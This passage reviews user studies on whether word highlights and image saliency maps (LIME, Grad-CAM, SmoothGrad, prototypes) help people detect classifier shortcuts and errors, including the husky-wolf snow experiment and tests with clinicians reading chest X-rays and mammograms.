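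The newsgroup participants judged a whole classifier, while the beer reviewers judged one answer at a time. A single highlighted word unrelated to the topic, such as "Posting", can be enough reason to reject a classifier, even if it labeled that post correctly. It usually did, because the word predicted the label very well within the forum. Such a word is therefore a reason to distrust the classifier on other texts, but weak evidence that the answer at hand is wrong.

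When a classifier is wrong, the highlighted words often still look reasonable. One of Bansal and colleagues' examples is a book review that opens with praise and ends badly, which the model wrongly called positive with 62.7% confidence. If the display highlights only the praise, readers see words that are in fact positive and may miss the ending. The model made its mistake in weighing the praise against the rest of the review, and readers cannot see that from the praise alone. Even a perfectly faithful explanation could have this problem.

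Some invented numbers show how little a reasonable-looking list can tell a user. Suppose a classifier is right 84% of the time, and its highlighted words look reasonable for 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. After seeing reasonable words, the user should raise the probability that the answer is right only to

$$\frac{0.84\times0.95}{0.84\times0.95+0.16\times0.85}=0.85$$

When the highlighted words are absurd, the probability that the answer is right falls only to 0.64. A user who feels much more confident because the words make sense is therefore making a mistake, even though the explanation contains nothing false.

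Someone judging a classifier also has several chances to notice a fault. A fault that affects many posts can show up in any of the six that the person reads, and submodular pick makes this more likely. Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer sees only one list. In some tasks, moreover, most people can't tell which words would be absurd. A participant in Lai and Tan's study noticed that the fake review among the training examples used "my" and "I" often, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Without such an example, few people would know whether "my" is a sensible reason to call a hotel review fake.

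### Misreading the colours

So far, the assumption has been that people at least read the weights correctly. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested this with 50 people and 150 short sentences from reviews. The words in each sentence were shaded red, with darker shades marking more important words. People rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The researchers chose the shades at random, separately for each person, to distinguish the effect of the colour from that of the word.

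The colour had by far the strongest influence, as it should. But several other properties also changed the ratings:

- **Word length:** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise.
- **Sentence length:** Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- **Sentiment:** Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour justified.
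- **Other words:** A word seemed more important if the rest of the sentence was paler.
- **Practice:** Ratings rose over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of sentiment suggests that people rated words partly by how important they themselves would consider them, which was not the question they were asked. One participant saw a full stop highlighted in red after "Room was amazing" and rated its importance only 3, unsure why a full stop would matter. This habit is a particular problem when people look for shortcuts, because it leads them to play down the words that should surprise them.

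The effect of word length appeared again in a German study with 25 people and in another English study with 60 people, the latter using real weights from integrated gradients. Some other effects appeared in only one or two of the three studies. For example, capitalised words got higher ratings in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length, capitalisation and practice with Wikipedia texts and Shapley values.

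Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the study with 60 people. One replaced the colours with a small bar for each word, all of the same width and on a fixed scale. This removed the effect of word length. The other used the earlier ratings to predict people's errors, then made the words they would overrate paler and the words they would underrate darker. This removed the effect of practice but caused word length to distort the ratings in a new way. Neither correction stopped people from judging a word by comparison with the others in its sentence, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed scale to do so.

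## What people conclude from highlighted or cropped images

The best-known evidence that cropped images help people is an experiment in which graduate students worked out that a classifier was recognising wolves by the surrounding snow. Later experiments with control groups confirm that highlighted regions can expose this kind of shortcut. Results are much less encouraging when people must judge whether a single answer is right.

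### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on the output of an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

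The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The experiment had three steps:

1. The students saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow.
2. They said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart.
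3. They saw the same ten photographs again, now with LIME's crops, and answered the same questions.

Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent.

| | Before the crops | After the crops |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

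The students also became more certain. Before they saw the crops, even those who mentioned snow had suggested other patterns as well.

The change in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance, because at least 13 students must have started naming snow and at most two can have stopped. The change in trust is less clear, since up to three students may have gained trust while others lost it. At least one student named snow and still trusted the classifier.

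None of the students saw a good classifier, so the experiment doesn't show that crops help people tell good classifiers from bad ones. A crop of irregular patches on a grey background can look odd even if the classifier is good, and a display that made people distrust every classifier would also have reduced the number of students who trusted this one from 10 to 3.

The study also had no control group. Participants answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, so some may have noticed the snow on the second look, or taken the repeated question as a hint that they had missed something. A group that saw the pictures twice without crops would have shown how often this happens.

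The shortcut was also very easy to find. Snow fills a large part of the picture, is easy to name and clearly isn't part of the animal. The students knew from their courses that classifiers can learn such accidental patterns, and the classifier's two mistakes were strong hints. Twelve students had suspected the background from the predictions alone.

### The same task with separate groups

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky and wolf task with a better design. Instead of asking about trust, they tested whether people could predict the classifier's answers to new pictures. They recruited people online and analysed the answers of 723 who passed their screening, about 30 for each combination of task and display. Each person saw only one kind of display:

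- the classifier's predictions without a map;
- the predictions with a heat map from one of six explanation methods;
- the predictions with a map of whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture, which a program computed without using the classifier.

The last group controlled for the possibility that seeing any map makes people look more carefully. Everyone studied five pictures, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new ones without maps. They did this three times. In the husky task, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals.

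There were two other tasks. In one, the classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that have similar leaf shapes, so the useful clues were details such as the veins and the edge. In the other, a ResNet-50 had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

| What people studied with the predictions | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
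|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points, and the unrelated map didn't raise it at all. The benefit therefore came from what the Grad-CAM map showed about the classifier, not from a second look or from seeing colours on the screen. This is better evidence for the original experiment's conclusion than that experiment provided, although people saw heat maps instead of LIME's crops.

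In the leaf task, the deciding features were inside the leaf, and the maps still helped people who knew nothing about botany, probably because they showed which details to compare. No single method was best for both tasks. The plain gradient was among the least useful for the huskies and among the most useful for the leaves.

None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspected that this was because maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, which is little help if both classes look alike there. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more similar. The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is based on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

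Deletion scores, which are meant to measure how faithful a map is to the classifier, didn't predict which maps would help people. Some of the least useful methods had the best scores, so a lack of faithfulness doesn't seem to explain why some maps didn't help.

### Deciding whether a label is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Each photograph came with the network's label and its confidence. Some people saw everyday ImageNet photographs and others saw pictures of 120 dog breeds. The network had labelled a third of the pictures correctly and a third wrongly. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had changed the pixels slightly to make the network fail.

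One group saw nothing else, and two saw a heat map from an explanation method. A fourth group saw a map from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier. The fifth saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the new picture.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | ImageNet, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
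|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation (a search for the pixels that best preserve the class score) | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, showing the similar pictures worked significantly better than showing Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, showing either the similar pictures or extremal perturbation worked significantly worse than showing nothing extra.

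Heat maps look better if one leaves out the adversarial pictures and weights the others by how common they are in practice. On ImageNet, people then judged 84.8% of labels correctly with the classifier's confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence got 80.8% right. Heat maps therefore helped with ordinary photographs of familiar things, but a map of the most conspicuous object, which contains no information about the classifier, helped about as much as the real explanations. The benefit may have come from directing people's attention to the object rather than from showing them how the network reached its answer.

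On dog breeds, people who saw heat maps did worse than the automatic rule, even on ordinary pictures. Only people who saw similar training pictures did better than the rule, scoring 82.9% against its 81.1%.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the difference with examples. The network labelled a bird, a bee eater, as a "lorikeet". The three training pictures showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee eater lacks, so people could see the label was wrong. Heat maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. For dogs, the heat maps tended to highlight a broad area of the body, while the training pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one. With adversarial dog pictures, both kinds of explanation tended to make people accept wrong labels.

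The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts. The six who used training pictures judged 76.7% of the labels correctly, and the five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.0% correctly, but the groups were too small to support a firm conclusion.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of image explanation with 950 people in 19 studies. They mostly used photographs of birds and hid the species names, so that people had to rely on the explanations. In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM, they believed 72.4% of the right predictions but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, if a network is right 80% of the time, the predictions people believe are right only 81% of the time.

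Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But people might have approved two thirds of the wrong answers without any explanation, because they expected the network to be good. The study had no comparison group without explanations, since people given neither names nor maps would have had nothing to go by. It therefore shows that the maps didn't help people much to reject wrong answers, but not that the maps made people believe those answers.

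The second task is more informative because people couldn't simply approve an answer. They saw four possible answers for the same bird, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. In the Grad-CAM study, people also had to pick the answer they thought the network had given.

| With Grad-CAM maps of birds | Picked the correct species | Picked the network's answer |
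|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| When the network was wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, people could still often tell from the maps which answer it had chosen, but they identified the correct answer no more often than by guessing. The maps contained almost no information about whether the network's decision was right.

People valued the explanations even though the maps barely helped them find mistakes. They would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

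People did somewhat better with ProtoPNet, which matches regions to training pictures, believing 73.2% of its right answers and 53.6% of its wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test was unfair to such networks, because it grouped the training examples by class, which the networks don't do, and hid how strongly each region matched. This objection doesn't apply to the heat maps.

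### From the right place to the right reason

If a map highlights the dog in a picture of a dog, most people take it as a sign that the network understood the picture. Specialists do this too; Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, concluded from a highlighted fretboard that their guitar classifier was behaving reasonably.

Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its heat map covers the collapsed lung. A doctor would probably find this reassuring. But doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air, and the tube is visible on the X-ray. If many of the training images show patients who already had a tube, the classifier may have learned to detect the tube instead. It would then do well on patients who had already been diagnosed and miss those who hadn't. The heat map would cover the same area whether the classifier relied on the lung or the tube.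 Cropping the image to that area wouldn't help, because the crop would contain both.

A doctor who trusts a diagnosis because the map highlights the lung assumes three things: that the map is correct, that the classifier responded to the same property of the lung as a doctor would, and that this property led it to the right diagnosis. Even a perfect map supports only the first assumption. The fox classifier may well have relied on the ears, as a zoologist might, and still have picked the wrong one of the two species.

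A highlight in the wrong place is usually more informative than one in the right place. If a classifier calls a husky a wolf and the highlight falls on the snow, a reader can see the fault without knowing whether the classifier responded to the snow's colour or its texture, because neither is a good reason for the label. Highlighted images are therefore better for finding faults than for confirming that there are none.

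Some standard scores for explanation methods depend on the same inference. The pointing game, for example, counts a map as correct if its strongest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. Such scores are also poor predictors of whether a map will help anyone. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how often people judged labels correctly, and the highest correlation was 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well Grad-CAM located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

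### Chest X-rays and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician viewed nine patient descriptions and was randomly assigned to see the model's predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-rays.

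Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models, for instance, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports the results:

| | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heat maps | +2.9 points |
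| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |

Without help from a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The heat maps added little to the benefit of the accurate model and didn't prevent the harm from the biased one.

One of the X-rays belonged to a patient without pneumonia. The biased model's map highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a map that highlighted bones should have been a clear warning, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

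Differences between the tasks probably explain much of why graduate students noticed the snow but experienced clinicians didn't act on the bones. Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students how the classifier worked and whether they trusted it, after ten examples of the same fault. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient and saw only a few biased predictions. They also had to know that highlighted bones meant the model had used them. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that a clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself".

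### More tests with clinicians

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Almost half were from 2025. The evidence is weaker than one might expect from 51 studies, because the median study involved ten clinicians and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

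Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement, but in some of those 23 the improvement came mostly from the AI's answer and not from the explanation. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), for example, had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made after seeing the maps were wrong.

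Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, including maps that located the tumour. The clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the detailed explanations than with the AI's suggestion alone, and found them harder to understand. Their trust in the AI didn't change significantly.

Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found the opposite, and the other two found no effect or mixed effects. In one of the negative studies, by Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong.

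Ud Din and colleagues also discuss two experiments that they left out of the main review. In the larger one, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists. Heat maps, with or without a list of numerical features, didn't make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had made these explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't account for the result. In the other, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians looked at the explanations no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

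Studies in hospitals have had mixed results. Carlile, Hurt and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians an AI's predictions and Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported significantly better diagnoses at three centres when software with heat maps helped grade narrowed neck arteries on ultrasound videos. We can't tell from either result what the maps added to the predictions.

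### When highlighted images helped, and what else might

Highlighted images helped most when people studied the classifier over several pictures. They helped if the classifier relied on something obviously irrelevant, such as snow, or if people didn't know where to look, as with the leaves. They also helped a little with everyday photographs, whose labels people could check themselves. They helped least when someone had to accept or reject a single answer and even the right region looked much the same for several classes.

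Other displays give people something to compare. In a study by Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a highlighted region, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which also improved their accuracy. These were the two studies in which explanations gave some protection against the AI's mistakes, though both studies were small and found only small gains. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays make clinicians weigh alternatives, while a heat map only gives them something to look at.

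Another option is to show a counterfactual image, an altered version of the picture that the classifier would put in a different class. This can show which property mattered as well as where it is. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactual images, LIME or another kind of highlighting. People rated the counterfactual images higher for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But they weren't medical experts, and higher trust is only an advantage if the classifier is trustworthy.

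Examples can also mislead, as the pictures of nearly identical dog breeds did. Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) gave six clinicians explanations that combined examples with scores for medical features, and the clinicians' confidence rose for both wrong and right predictions.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heat map but adds names for what it shows, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. In a test, 58 participants saw a picture with one such feature highlighted and had to pick the matching set of examples out of five. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier methods that also explain predictions through visual features. This shows that people can recognise the features, but the test didn't include ordinary heat maps, and participants didn't have to judge whether the classifier's answer was right.
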